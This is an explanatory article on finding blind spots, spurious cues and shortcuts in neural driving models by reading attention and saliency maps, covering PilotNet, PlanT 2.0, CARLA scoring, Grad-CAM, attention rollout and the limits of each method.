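# Finding and fixing weaknesses in driving models from their attention maps

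## Driving models and what counts as a weakness

A driving model is a neural network that turns sensor data, or a list of surrounding objects, into steering and speed or into a planned path. Automated cars conventionally use separate programs to detect objects, predict how they will move, and plan a path around them, and engineers can inspect what each program passes to the next. A driving model replaces some or all of those programs with a single network, whose braking and turning depend on a very large number of learned values that no engineer wrote. To see what the network relies on, developers often draw an attention map, a picture of how heavily it weighs each part of the scene. They search the map for things the model overlooks and cues it should not depend on, then change the data, the training or the design.

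### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest driving models take a camera image and return a steering angle. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes one of these, PilotNet, which the chip maker NVIDIA trained on road images paired with a human driver's steering angles. The engineers did not specify which parts of an image matter, so they didn't have to foresee every rule, but they also didn't know which features of the road the network had learned to use. Some models of this type also take a command such as "turn left", because an image alone cannot show which way to go at a junction.

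Other models never receive an image. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents a planner that takes a list of objects and a coarse map of the nearby roads. The objects are vehicles, pedestrians, emergency vehicles, construction-site obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights, each represented as a box with a position, a heading and a speed. The planner outputs two rows of points. The first row is evenly spaced along the road and determines where the car should steer. The second gives the car's intended position at successive moments over the next two seconds, which determines its speed. An ordinary controller converts the points into steering and pedal movements. Because the list comes straight from a simulator, faulty detection cannot explain the model's mistakes. Researchers can also delete or move one object and run the model again, which is much harder to do cleanly with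 a camera image.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a driving model built on a large model of images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys these models. Their inputs typically include images from cameras all around the ego vehicle (the car the model drives), a written instruction, and the ego state, which is the car's speed, heading and recent motion. Some models also use laser scans. The output may be a path, text, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake, and some models write out their reasoning before they plan. In some designs the language model produces the path itself, while in others it gives written advice or an internal summary to a separate, faster planner that produces the path.

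The use of a single network to steer a vehicle dates to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN. Its network took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser laser image, and chose among 45 directions of travel. *ALVINN* reports that, after training on 1,200 artificial road images, the network steered a van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. PilotNet later applied the approach to highway driving. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the best version used one front camera and drove about 500 km on average between human takeovers. By then, PilotNet produced a path instead of a steering angle. Researchers meanwhile turned to transformers, the network design that also underlies language models. They then brought language models themselves into driving, with early systems such as DriveMLM and GPT-Driver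 and, today, VLA models.

### Learning by copying a driver

Developers commonly train these models by imitation learning, in which the network learns to copy the recorded actions of a human or programmed expert driver. For example, in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) recorded 80 hours of driving by an automated expert in a simulator, storing the camera image, the navigation command and the expert's action at each moment. They then trained the network to minimize the average difference between its steering and the expert's over those moments.

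The expert can also be a person. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human drove a simulated car using a real steering wheel and pedals. The driver kept below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a network that copies this driver is not taught to stop at red lights.

The training procedure does not distinguish the cause of an action from things that merely accompany it. Suppose the expert brakes for pedestrians, and pedestrians appear in the recordings only at zebra crossings. The stripes then predict braking about as well as the pedestrians do, so the network can lower its training error by using either.

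A model that learns by copying an expert also has no training examples of situations the expert never encountered. Pomerleau warned that the training data must include examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as accurate driving. Codevilla and colleagues disturbed their expert's driving in a tenth of the data to produce such recoveries.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

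In an open-loop test, the model receives a moment from recorded driving and proposes a steering angle or a path, and the tester measures how far this is from what the expert did. The next moment also comes from the recording, whatever the model proposed. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the next image shows the road from that new position.

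Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, but they can be a poor guide to driving. Codevilla and colleagues trained a varied set of networks, scored them on both open-loop tests and driving, and found that two networks with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Part of the reason is how the errors are distributed over time. Small steering errors that alternate between left and right make the car wobble around the correct path, while errors of the same average size that always go to one side end in a crash.

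Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) revisit the question for newer models in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. Using published results for seven models, they compare path error, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, with a closed-loop driving score out of 100. UniAD had the smallest path error, 0.73, but the second-lowest driving score, about 38. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the highest driving score, about 66. If smaller errors always meant better driving, the rank correlation would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, and the correlation calculated from the seven pairs they print is even weaker, at −0.14. With so few models, neither value differs reliably from zero.

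More elaborate open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better. The NAVSIM benchmark checks a planned path for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress, among other things, while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. Its ranking of eight models was close to the closed-loop ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. The sample is small, and there were exceptions. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overcautious driving that the closed-loop test penalises. They also suspect a snowball effect, in which small deviations from the right path compound until the car fails. Wang's team and Codevilla's were both studying measurement, and neither repaired a driving model.

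### CARLA and its driving score

Much closed-loop research takes place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *CARLA*, partly because some scenes, such as a child running in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage. Researchers choose the weather, the light, the traffic and the car's sensors, and the simulator logs collisions and other infractions. It can also supply the exact position of every moving object, which lets a programmed expert drive well enough for models to learn from it.

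CARLA's public leaderboard gives each route a driving score: the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, define the penalty as

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where each n counts the infractions of one type and each c is the weight of that type. Hitting a pedestrian weighs 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.70, hitting a fixed object 0.60, running a red light 0.40 and running a stop sign 0.25. A car that covers 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets P = 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), about 0.48, and a driving score of about 38.

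Older results use the rule in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, which multiplies the penalty by a factor for every infraction, for instance 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The same drive scores about 34 under this rule. The rule could also reward stopping early. A car that hits another vehicle in every quarter of its route scores 50 × 0.6², or 18, if it stops halfway, but only 100 × 0.6⁴, or 13, if it finishes. Entrants noticed this, and in March 2025 CARLA replaced the formula and advised against comparing scores across the two versions. Under the new rule, the same car scores about 21 for stopping halfway and 26 for finishing.

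A driving score is also hard to interpret without knowing which routes it was measured on. PlanT 2.0 reached a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes that covers 44 kinds of traffic situation. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km, the same model reached 28.6 on a version of the score adapted to long drives.

### From a score to a cause

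The leaderboard returns a file of infractions with each score. CARLA's published example lists a red light that the car ran, with the coordinates, and the spot where the car left its route, but not the reason for either. The network may have given the light no weight, followed a car in front that had crossed on amber, or detected the red light but planned to stop five metres too late. The scoring formula counts each of these failures as 0.40, but they need different fixes.

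Gerstenecker and colleagues complain of exactly this: anyone can look at the scenes in which a model fails, and the underlying reason stays hard to find. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of methods for explaining such systems, count debugging by developers among the main uses of an explanation. Hence the wish to see what a model was looking at when it went wrong. ("Looking at" is shorthand, here and later, for giving weight to a part of the input.)

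*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 *Nature* article reprinted by *Scientific American*, describes a failure from 1991. A Humvee that Pomerleau had trained to steer itself suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. The failure was obvious at once, but to find its cause he had to test the network's responses to many different images in the laboratory. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge disrupted that cue. The article doesn't describe a repair.

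### Blind spots, spurious cues and shortcuts

The grass is an example of a spurious cue, an input that correlates with the right action in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Grass ran alongside the road while Pomerleau was training the network, so steering by the grass gave the same result as steering by the road until the car reached the bridge.

A shortcut is a rule that relies on a spurious cue, so it works on the training data but fails elsewhere. PlanT 2.0 learned one for passing an obstacle through the oncoming lane. The programmed expert it learned from pulled out only when that lane was free, so in the recordings, a car that had already turned outwards had a clear road. The model learned to use its own angle as a sign that it could go. When Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car by hand while traffic was approaching, the model still planned to drive on.

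A blind spot is something that should affect the driving but that the model consistently fails to attend to or use. CARLA's construction sites have a large warning sign with cones behind it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0 failed to react to the obstacle, because it had been responding to the cones. They proposed more varied training data for both the shortcut and the blind spot, but did not make the change and retest the driving.

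### Three kinds of fault

It helps to sort such cases by what the model attends to and how it uses that information. The model doesn't attend to the warning sign, or at least doesn't use it, while it does attend to the grass, which it shouldn't. The two faults often occur together because a network is unlikely to learn other cues when one is enough in training, as when the cones made the sign unnecessary.

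A model can also attend to the right object but use the information wrongly. Gerstenecker and colleagues moved an entire construction site into the opposite lane, where it no longer blocked the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 still planned a swerve, as though the site were in its own lane. The site clearly affected the plan, but the model used its location wrongly, so more attention to the site would not fix the error.

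Human drivers have a comparable failing. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes "looked but failed to see" accidents, in which a driver at a T-junction pulls out in front of an approaching motorcycle, bicycle or car. An eye tracker records where drivers look, but drivers don't always take in what they look at. Attention maps have a similar limit, since a map may look normal when a model attends to a pedestrian but brakes too late.

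### What an attention map shows

Many recent driving models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are units of input or output such as a patch of an image, an object in a list, a word, or a point on the planned path. In a series of steps, it updates each token with information from other tokens, computing from the current scene how much to take from each. These amounts are the attention weights. An attention map displays them over the corresponding inputs or outputs, as bright and dark areas on a camera image or as shading on each vehicle in a view from above. For networks without attention weights, such as PilotNet, developers instead use the network's gradients or activations to compute a saliency map, which shows how important each input is.

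Suppose a car is approaching a crossing. If the attention map is bright over the traffic light, the developer has some evidence that the model used the light in planning. If the map is dark over traffic lights in many scenes, they are a candidate blind spot. If it is repeatedly bright over a shop front, the shop front is a candidate spurious cue.

They remain candidates because an attention weight describes the mixing at one step, and later steps may barely use what the network mixed in. To find out whether the light affected the driving, a developer can run a removal test by deleting or masking the light, keeping the rest of the scene fixed, and measuring how the planned speed or path changes. The size of that change is the light's relevance. Gerstenecker and colleagues found the unused warning sign similarly, by removing the cones from the list and rerunning the planner.

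## How attention maps are computed

Different methods compute attention maps from different values inside the network, so two methods can produce different maps of the same scene. To judge how far to trust a bright patch, a developer has to know which values the method used and which it left out.

### Soft attention over a grid of image features

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Several layers produce a coarse grid with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, at each position. Soft attention adds a small network that gives each position a weight, then multiplies that position's feature vector by the weight before later layers use it.

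Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering network of this kind. They shrink each camera frame to 80 by 160 pixels, and five convolutional layers turn it into a grid of 10 by 20 positions with 64 numbers at each. For every position i, the network computes a score eᵢ from the feature vector there and from a memory of earlier frames. The attention weight is

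αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e₂₀₀))

The softmax function converts the 200 scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose one position scores 3 and the other 199 score 0. The first gets a weight of about 0.09 and each of the others about 0.005. The attention map shows the first position as a single bright spot, 20 times stronger than any other, even though the other positions together receive 91% of the attention.

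The weights always sum to 1, even on an empty road, so they are relative, and a brighter patch in one place means less weight elsewhere. The attention layer is also a first filter, which has to pass on anything that might matter. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes in the part of the image where road signs usually stand. Later layers may ignore these, so they describe the highlighted regions as potential influences and follow up with removal tests.

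The grid limits how precisely the map can locate anything. It has 10 rows and 20 columns for an image of 80 by 160 pixels, so each weight covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The image is already a shrunken copy of the camera frame, and a distant traffic light may share its block with the sky and part of a building. To display the map, Kim and Canny enlarge it eightfold and blur it, which makes it look smooth and more detailed than the 200 weights it is made from.

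Each feature vector also draws on pixels outside its own block. Kim and Canny took their convolutional layers from PilotNet. The first three layers use filters 5 positions wide that move two positions at a time, and the last two use filters 3 wide that move one at a time. A feature in the first layer therefore depends on a window 5 pixels wide, which grows to 13, 29, 45 and finally 61 pixels in the later layers. The final window, 61 by 61 pixels, spans three quarters of the image's height. If the map is bright over a patch of road, the information may have come from a car beside it.

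The attention map doesn't show everything that affects the steering. Kim and Canny's network feeds its memory of earlier frames directly into the steering output, so a truck that has just left the picture can still influence the car. The network also multiplies the whole weighted grid by a single number between 0 and 1, computed for each frame, so two frames can have identical maps even though the network uses the image much more in one than in the other.

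### VisualBackProp

PilotNet has no attention weights. To see what it used, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, devised a saliency map that takes less computation than running the network itself, so that it could run live in a test car. It uses the network's activations, meaning the filter responses that the network has already computed for the current image:

1. In each convolutional layer, average the responses of all the filters, which leaves one grid per layer.
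2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids position by position.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid, and continue until the mask is as large as the image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

The deep grids hold mostly information the network has kept, but they are coarse. The shallow grids are sharp but full of irrelevant detail. When the grids are multiplied together, a pixel stays bright only if the filters responded there at every level, and the resulting map is much finer than a 10 by 20 grid.

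Bojarski, Firner and colleagues define a pixel's true contribution by following every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer and multiplying terms of the form w × a / (a + b) along each one. Here a is an activation, b is the bias (a constant the network adds at that point), and w is the learned strength of the connection. VisualBackProp multiplies only the activations, so it can overstate a pixel's contribution. If a filter responds strongly to a shadow and the next layer multiplies that response by nearly zero, or by a negative number, the shadow still appears bright in the map.

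The calculation also ignores PilotNet's last three layers, which come after the convolutional ones and convert the features into a steering value. None of the four steps involves steering. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which describes the same algorithm, notes that because the algorithm ignores these layers, it can't be said to find the regions that truly contribute to the output.

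In their 2017 paper on PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues checked the maps against the steering. They widened the highlighted regions in 200 images by 30 pixels and shifted only the widened regions sideways. The steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. So the maps found the broad areas that PilotNet steered by. They are less reliable for fine detail, because a 30-pixel margin around a lane line also includes a good deal of road. The team used the maps to explain the network and did not report repairing it.

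### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tie the map to a particular output. The developer picks an output y, such as an image classifier's score for "dog". Let Aᵏ be the grid of responses from filter k in the last convolutional layer. The gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ measures how much y would change if the response in row i and column j rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this over all Z positions to get one importance value for each filter:

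gₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the grids, each multiplied by its importance, and replaces negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ gₖAᵏ)

The map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, which is 14 by 14 for VGG, a widely used image classifier. Unlike VisualBackProp, the method includes every layer between that one and the output in its calculation. It works for any output that has a gradient, so a developer can apply it to a steering angle or a planned speed.

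However, both formulas suit a classifier better than a driving model. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals because those regions probably belong to another class of object. But a steering angle has two directions. If positive values mean right, the map shows only what pushes the car to the right, and the developer has to reverse the sign and compute the map again to see what pushes it to the left.

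Averaging gradients over positions can also make Grad-CAM miss objects that affect the steering. For example, a filter might respond to parked cars. A parked car on either side should move the steering toward the other side, so the gradients might be +0.4 on one side of the image and −0.4 on the other. These average to zero, so Grad-CAM would give the filter no importance and leave parked cars on both sides out of the map.

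Gradients also describe only the effect of small changes. If a model already plans a full stop for a pedestrian, a slightly stronger response to the pedestrian may not change the plan. The gradient is then close to zero, even though the pedestrian is the reason for the stop.

### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without using a trained network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. In road scenes, it would be easy to mistake such a map for an explanation of the network, because lane markings, kerbs and the outlines of cars are all strong edges, and an edge detector would mark much of what a careful driver watches.

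"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tests whether a map depends on what the network learned. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and redraws the map after each step. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change. Maps made from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

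Two more methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs were scrambled, a change not visible from brightness alone, so parts of the bird that had counted for the classification now counted against it.

A second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network on them. The network can memorise the wrong labels, but on new images it does no better than guessing. In such a network, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape had no connection with its label.

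Later work weakened the case against particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the images in the original test mostly contain one centred object. Even an untrained network may respond to that object, so a sound method could give similar maps before and after the network is randomised. They built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they placed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the one from a chosen group. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test, as plain gradients did. They concluded that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad.

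*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also found a fault in the scoring. The test rewards a map for being dissimilar after randomisation, so noisy methods, including plain gradients, score well because pure noise is very dissimilar from any other map. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient methods, although it had ranked below them under randomisation. They also showed that randomising later layers should change a good map only to a limited extent, because later layers can't make a region important, such as the surface of a lake, if the early layers don't respond to it.

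*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test from classifiers to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer's maps. Evidence from Binder's and Yona's teams suggests that the test is a reasonable way to reject a map that doesn't depend on the network, but a poor way to rank the maps that pass. For VisualBackProp, part of the result can be predicted without an experiment. Randomising PilotNet's last three layers would ruin its steering but leave the map unchanged, because the calculation never uses those layers.

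### Many layers and many heads

A transformer's attention weights form a square table with one row and one column per token. The network computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It multiplies the query of the receiving token by the key of each token it might draw on, and applies a softmax to the resulting scores. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, write the table as

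A = softmax(QKᵀ / √p)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys of all the tokens and p is the length of each query. Row i gives the proportions in which token i draws on all the tokens, itself included, and each row sums to 1.

Each layer of a transformer computes several of these tables in parallel, one for each attention head. PlanT 2.0, the planner that works from a list of objects, has eight layers with eight heads each, which makes 64 tables for a single traffic scene. A developer has to combine them to draw one map.

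Developers usually begin by averaging the heads within each layer, which can hide a specialised head. If one of eight heads gives a pedestrian a weight of 0.8 and the others give almost none, the average is about 0.1. There are three common ways to combine the layers.

The simplest method keeps only the last layer's attention table, since that layer is the last mixing step before the output. But by then the tokens no longer represent single objects. A token that initially represented a car has taken in information from its neighbours in every earlier layer, so a high weight on it may reflect that information rather than the car.

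*PlanT* (2022), the paper on PlanT 2.0's predecessor, adds up the attention weights from all layers and heads. It uses only the row for a special token that represents no object and gathers information from the whole scene. The sum counts early and late layers equally, but it ignores the connections between layers, so it misses information that reaches the output through another token. In some scenes, a vehicle close behind the car had the highest total, above the object that mattered.

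**Attention rollout.** Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the information back through the layers. Each layer of a transformer adds the newly mixed information to what the token already held. To represent this, they average each layer's table A with the identity matrix I, a table in which every token draws only on itself:

Ã = ½A + ½I

They then multiply these tables together, from the last layer down to the first:

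R = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁

The entry for an output token and an object is a sum over all the routes by which information could have passed from the object to the token. Each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

### A worked example

Take a transformer with two layers, one head and three tokens: a plan token, from which the model reads the planned speed, a car and a pedestrian. In the first layer, the car's token draws mainly on the pedestrian, perhaps because the car is waiting for that person to cross. The weights are:

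| Layer and receiving token | from plan | from car | from pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, plan | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, plan | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In the last layer, the plan token's weight is 0.6 on the car and 0.3 on the pedestrian, so the car gets twice as much. Summing the weights over both layers gives the car 0.8 and the pedestrian 0.9, which is nearly a tie.

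For rollout, averaging with the identity matrix changes the plan token's row in layer 2 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. In layer 1, the weights on the pedestrian become 0.30 for the plan token, 0.40 for the car and 0.90 for the pedestrian itself. Information about the pedestrian can reach the plan by three routes:

- The plan token takes it in during layer 1 and keeps it: 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165.
- The car takes it in during layer 1 and passes it on in layer 2: 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.120.
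- The pedestrian's own token keeps it until layer 2: 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135.

The pedestrian's total is 0.42. The same calculation gives the car 0.055 + 0.165 + 0.0075, or about 0.23, and the remaining 0.35 goes to the plan token itself. Rollout therefore ranks the pedestrian first, with almost twice the car's score. A developer who looked only at the last layer might report that the model ignores the pedestrian, even though the plan token drew heavily on the pedestrian in the first layer and took in more information about the pedestrian through the car.

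### How well rollout traces information

Abnar and Zuidema tested the idea on language. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's weights and 0.71 with rollout. The correlation was almost as high, at 0.69, for the weights in the first layer, before any mixing, but the third layer's weights had no useful correlation. This fits their explanation that weights in later layers are misleading because the tokens have already mixed.

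The advantage doesn't carry over to every model. For a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative, Abnar and Zuidema compared both methods with gradients and found correlations of 0.09 for the last layer and 0.13 for rollout, both too low to be of much use. In driving, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) found in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that none of the three methods reliably picks out the objects that a removal test identifies.

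In deep networks, rollout multiplies many tables whose rows sum to 1, which tends to make the rows alike. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows grew more alike with depth in transformers trained to predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other medical data. In a driving model, every point on the planned path would then have nearly the same map, whichever object affected it. Since the multiplication itself can produce this pattern, Biccari and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones to see what training had added. The two groups gave different profiles, but that doesn't establish that the highly ranked inputs affect the prediction.

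Rollout also doesn't produce a map for a specific output, so it can't distinguish an object that raises the planned speed from one that lowers it. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) produces a different map for each class the network can predict by combining relevance scores for each head with gradients and removing negative contributions. Each map requires a backward pass through the network. In networks where each token can draw only on earlier tokens, as in most language models, early tokens collect more attention simply because more tokens can draw on them. Abnar and Zuidema advise adjusting for this before using rollout.

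### Weights on objects and on groups of tokens

When the input is a list of objects, each weight belongs to a whole vehicle or pedestrian, and the problems of a coarse image grid disappear. The developer still has to decide which outputs to read. PlanT 2.0 derives its speed from two of its output tokens and its steering from another 20. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compute an object's score by adding its weights over all 22:

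score(o) = Σ A(y, o), over the 2 speed tokens and the 20 path tokens y

With the last-layer and rollout methods, each output token distributes a total weight of 1, so the speed tokens supply at most 2/22, or 9%, of the combined score. A car ahead that should make the model brake but not change its path could rank low for that reason alone. Reading the speed tokens and the path tokens separately avoids this.

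Sometimes the question is about a type of input rather than a single object, such as whether a model relies more on its cameras or on the ego state. The attention share of a group of tokens is the total weight on that group divided by the total weight on all tokens. Larger groups collect more weight, so the share should be compared with what the group would get if every token had equal weight. Suppose a model has 600 image tokens, 390 text tokens and 10 ego-state tokens, and the image gets 60% of the attention while the ego state gets 10%. Equal weights would also give the image 60% but would give the ego state only 1%, so the average ego-state token gets ten times as much attention as the average image token.

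### Why a weight does not measure dependence

An attention weight sets how much information the network takes from an object, but it doesn't show what that information is. The network converts each token into another list of numbers, called its value, and then adds these values together in proportion to their weights.

The simplest case makes the difference exact. Take a single attention step and suppose that the model reads its planned speed directly from the mix. Let w be the weight on one object, v the speed that its value alone would give, and m the speed that the weighted average of all the other values would give. The planned speed is wv + (1 − w)m. If a developer deletes the object, the softmax spreads its weight over the others in proportion, and the planned speed becomes m. The change is

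wv + (1 − w)m − m = w(v − m)

An object's relevance is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and that of everything else. A car with a weight of 0.6 whose value differs from the rest by 0.1 m/s changes the plan by 0.06 m/s. A pedestrian with a weight of 0.3 and a difference of 4 m/s changes it by 1.2 m/s, which is 20 times as much, even though the car is twice as bright on the attention map.

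In a full transformer, the gap between weight and relevance can be wider. Biccari and colleagues note that rollout leaves out the conversion into values, a further conversion after mixing, the rescaling of each token's numbers, and the small networks that process every token between attention steps. Any of these can amplify or cancel a difference between two objects. Deleting an object can also alter the queries and keys of the remaining tokens, so that the network mixes them in new proportions. A map of the original scene cannot show this change.

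## Reading the maps for missed and misplaced attention

Developers read an attention map by comparing it with what they expect a good driver to attend to. They usually base this expectation on traffic rules or their own driving, and sometimes on recordings of drivers' eye movements. A mismatch may indicate a weakness in the model, but the map or the expectation could be wrong instead.

### One map for each word

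A bright region often contains several things. *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2021) shows a street scene where a model decided that the car could not turn left. The map was bright on the left, where there were several vehicles and a double solid line that drivers may not cross. Either would rule out the turn, and the map couldn't show which the model had used.

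Chen's team at Purdue University therefore trained a network to write out its reasons, with a separate attention map for each word. They took 24,921 images from BDD-OIA, a collection of driving scenes labeled with the possible actions and the reasons for them. They kept six reasons, three for each side of the car: obstacles in the next lane, no lane on that side, or a solid line between the car and the next lane. They used 19,936 images for training and 4,985 for testing.

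A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A second network then writes the sentence one word at a time, keeping a running state h, a list of d numbers that depends on the image and the words so far. To choose word t, it compares the state with the features at every position:

Aₜ = softmax(x · hₜ₋₁ / √d)

Here x holds the feature vectors, converted to the same length as the state. Positions whose features resemble the state get high weights. The network uses the weighted features and the previous word to choose the next word. It learns which positions to weight only from the training penalty for wrong words.

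A fixed rule converts the reasons into actions. If the network outputs any of the three left-side reasons, the car cannot turn left, and the same rule applies to the right.

Chen and colleagues scored both outputs with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that the model gives) as 2PR / (P + R). Their best version reached 0.538 overall for reasons and 0.917 for actions. Part of the gap exists because several reasons lead to the same action. For example, a model that reports a solid line where there is no lane gives the wrong reason but is right about the turn.

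The action score is also less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues chose the images to show these six reasons, so nearly every image should rule out at least one turn. The images have 47,131 reasons, an average of 1.89 each, so they rule out an average of at most 1.89 turns. If the true average is 1.694, a program that always answered "cannot turn left, cannot turn right" would have a precision of 0.847, a recall of 1 and an F1, pooled over all images, of 0.917. All three versions of the network scored exactly 0.917 for actions, although their reason scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.538. This doesn't prove that they always did the same, but Chen and colleagues compared the versions only with one another, not with a program that always gives the same answer.

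### Does the model lack a concept of distance?

Chen and colleagues displayed the word-by-word maps for two test images. In the first, the maps were bright over the vehicles on both sides of the car, and the model gave the correct reasons. In the second, it found both the obstacles and the solid line on the left. But in both images, it attended to distant obstacles as well as near ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had no concept of distance and had not learned that only obstacles very close to the car should affect the action. They proposed labelling objects as nearer or further away and training the model to distinguish them. They did not create the labels or retrain the model, and they could not test its driving because it writes reasons and doesn't steer.

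Two images out of 4,985 can show that the model sometimes attends to distant obstacles, but not how often. Attending to a distant car also isn't a mistake in itself, because the network has to take in the car's features, such as its size in the picture, before it can judge how far away the car is.

If the model can't judge distance, it should raise false alarms, reporting "obstacles on the left lane" when the only vehicle there is far away. Chen and colleagues mark correct reasons in green and missed ones in red on the two displayed images, and they describe no false alarm of this kind. They could have looked for some in the existing test set by selecting images in which the nearest vehicle in the left lane is far away and counting how often the model still reported an obstacle. Without such a count, it is reasonable to suspect that the model lacks a concept of distance, but the suspicion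 is unconfirmed, and the proposed repair involves relabelling thousands of images.

In the same maps, the network tended to attend to both sides of the road when it wrote "left" or "right". Chen and colleagues suggest that it understands "left" by also working out which direction is "right". A simpler explanation also fits the maps. The network computes each map before it chooses the word, so it still has to decide between "left" and "right", and both sides of the road bear on that decision.

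Some of the maps aren't worth interpreting. The weights sum to 1 for every word, so the network has to attend to some part of the image even when it generates "the". Chen and colleagues tried adding a gate that could reduce the image's influence on such words, but the reason score was slightly lower with the gate (0.529) than without it (0.538).

### Maps too diffuse to read

Chen and colleagues could see which objects their maps picked out, but Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, faced a more basic problem at Waymo, the self-driving car company. They worked with ChauffeurNet, a driving model whose input is an overhead drawing of an 80-by-80-metre area. The drawing shows the lanes, the intended route, the traffic lights, and a box for each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The model plans the car's path as a series of points.

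When Kim and Bansal added ordinary soft attention, the kind Kim and Canny had used for steering, the maps highlighted nearly everything that could matter. A developer couldn't use them to find a missed object, because they left almost nothing unhighlighted. Ordinary soft attention does little to make a network selective. It weakens some positions, but the later layers still receive the whole grid and can amplify them again.

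Kim and Bansal's attentional bottleneck removes most of that freedom by compressing the weighted grid into a single list of numbers, z:

z = Σᵢ g(αᵢfᵢ, vᵢ)

At each of the 50 by 50 positions, fᵢ is the feature vector, αᵢ is its attention weight, and vᵢ is a code for the position. A small network, g, processes each position, and the model adds the results into one list of numbers. Because that list has to hold information from all 2,500 positions, irrelevant objects crowd out relevant ones, and the network does better if it concentrates its weights on a few positions. Without the position code, the sum would still include information that there was a pedestrian, but not the pedestrian's location.

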